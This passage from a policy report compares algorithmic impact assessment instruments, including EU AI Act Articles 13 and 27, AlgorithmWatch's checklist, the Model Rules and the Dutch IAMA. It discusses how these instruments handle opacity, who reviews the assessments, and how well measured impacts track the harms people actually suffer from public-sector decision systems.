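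Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs that Article 12 requires. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that this phrase excuses a system with no such ability, but the provider would still have a general duty to make the output interpretable.

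Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that score borrowers, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
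- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

None of these items directly concerns complexity or explainability. The benefit office could describe all six for a neural network whose decision rule nobody can state. Opacity might still come up under the risks of harm, because the office must take the provider's instructions into account there. The EU's AI Office is developing a template questionnaire for the assessment and could use it to ask explicitly whether staff can explain a decision. Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation once a decision has affected them.

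The Act also leaves out some opaque systems because it covers only AI. Its preamble excludes software that carries out rules written solely by people. A secret points table that caseworkers drew up by hand and a program like BOSCO are therefore probably outside the Act, even if they are used to decide who gets a benefit. The other three instruments don't have this gap. The Model Rules use the broader term "algorithmic decision-making system" to avoid disputes over whether a particular program counts as AI.

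### Who checks the answers

| Instrument | What triggers further duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch tool | One warning sign | Readers of the published report |
| Model Rules | A legal list or the screening score | An expert board and the public, for high-risk systems |
| Dutch assessment | High-risk AI or an algorithm with a large impact | Mainly the participants themselves |
| AI Act, Article 27 | High-risk use by certain organisations | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results |

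AlgorithmWatch's 2021 tool doesn't specify who should fill in the checklists. It recommends publishing the reports in a register of public-sector systems, so that researchers and journalists can examine them. If an authority has a good reason for secrecy, it should give the report to a suitable body, such as a supervisor, and name that body in the register. Loi and colleagues consider outside checks only part of the report's purpose, which is mainly to make the authority document and measure things it might otherwise neglect.

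The Model Rules provide the strongest check. A supervisory authority appoints the expert board through an open competition, whereas in Canada the department selects its own reviewers. Board members can't have ties to the authority or its suppliers. They may read the source code, examine the training data and test the system, although their main task is to assess the authority's report. The public then has at least 30 days to comment. A board with these powers could have read BOSCO's code before the Spanish ministry started using it, without seven years of requests and lawsuits.

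But the board examines a system only if the legislature has listed it as always high risk or the authority's own report concludes that it is high risk. An authority that underrates its system's risk can therefore avoid review by the people most likely to notice the mistake. Canada's rules have the same weakness. The legislature's list is the best protection because it doesn't depend on how anyone answers a question about opacity. The drafters left the list empty so that its contents could be debated politically, but they name systems that determine eligibility for social security as typical candidates.

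Even a thorough review under the Model Rules produces a report, not a licence. The supervisory authority can act to stop a public authority that hasn't made a proper assessment, but the Model Rules give it no equivalent power to stop one that has honestly reported that nobody can explain its system. The public authority decides whether to use such a system, subject to other laws and to the courts.

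The Dutch assessment instead has people with different expertise discuss the questions together and write down their reasoning. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes it as a tool for dialogue rather than a simple checklist. The February 2026 version is shorter, has a separate guidance document and marks the questions that correspond to Article 27. Utrecht University's *Dutch House of Representatives endorses mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms* reports that the lower house passed a motion to make the assessment mandatory. The motion is not law, and the interior ministry has continued to recommend the assessment and look into making it more binding for certain algorithms.

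### Measured impacts and actual harms

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues (2021) draw on the history of impact assessments in other fields to argue that an "impact" is something institutions construct in order to identify and deal with harms. An impact stands in for a harm and may be a bad substitute for it. They warn that organisations may choose impacts that are easy for them to measure but remote from what people suffer.

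The benefit office might measure the impact of a needless review by the average delay, which is 12 days. That may be a nuisance for a claimant with savings, but another claimant might miss a rent payment and lose her home. The average is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish between these cases. To reduce the harm, the office would need to know which claimants a delay would seriously harm.

A question about complexity is an even less direct way to find out about harm. Complexity may make a rule hard to know, which may stop a claimant from noticing a mistake, which may then cost her money. But she might spot the mistake without knowing the rule because the letter gives the wrong address, or she might understand the rule and have no way to appeal. It would be more direct to ask how many people the office has wrongly refused or delayed, and how many of them got the decision corrected.

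Metcalf and colleagues recommend defining impacts as close to the actual harms as possible and involving the people affected in doing so. Some instruments try to involve them. AlgorithmWatch, for example, has combined its revised tool with a method, developed by the organisation Intersections, for bringing affected people and employees into the assessment. Defining impacts close to actual harms is harder, because most assessments take place before anyone has used the system, when there are no wrong decisions to count. An office has to start with indirect measures of harm, but it can compare them with complaints and corrections later. It could do this during the reviews that the Model Rules would require after six months of use and then every two years.

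Complaints are an imperfect check too. The last question in AlgorithmWatch's 2021 checklist is whether staff or affected people have ever challenged the system's outputs. If nobody has, the system may be working well, or people may not know that it exists.

### What completed assessments have changed

Most evidence about these instruments concerns how people experienced them. Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* describes a trial of the Dutch assessment at 15 government organisations. Many participants were sceptical at first but had a good impression by the end, and they valued hearing legal, ethical and technical views together. They sometimes found the process time-consuming and thought some questions were less relevant. Data School's *Algoritmes in actie* (2026), a casebook from Utrecht University, recommends the assessment especially for projects with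 high-risk algorithms, where the time is easier to justify.

Such feedback helps improve a questionnaire, but participants can enjoy a discussion and still agree on a wrong answer. To check their written answers, somebody would have to compare them with the system itself, for example by asking a team whether its model is explainable and then testing whether its caseworkers can explain ten decisions. It would also help to know what each organisation changed afterwards, as Brännström and colleagues reported for the municipality's recruitment process.
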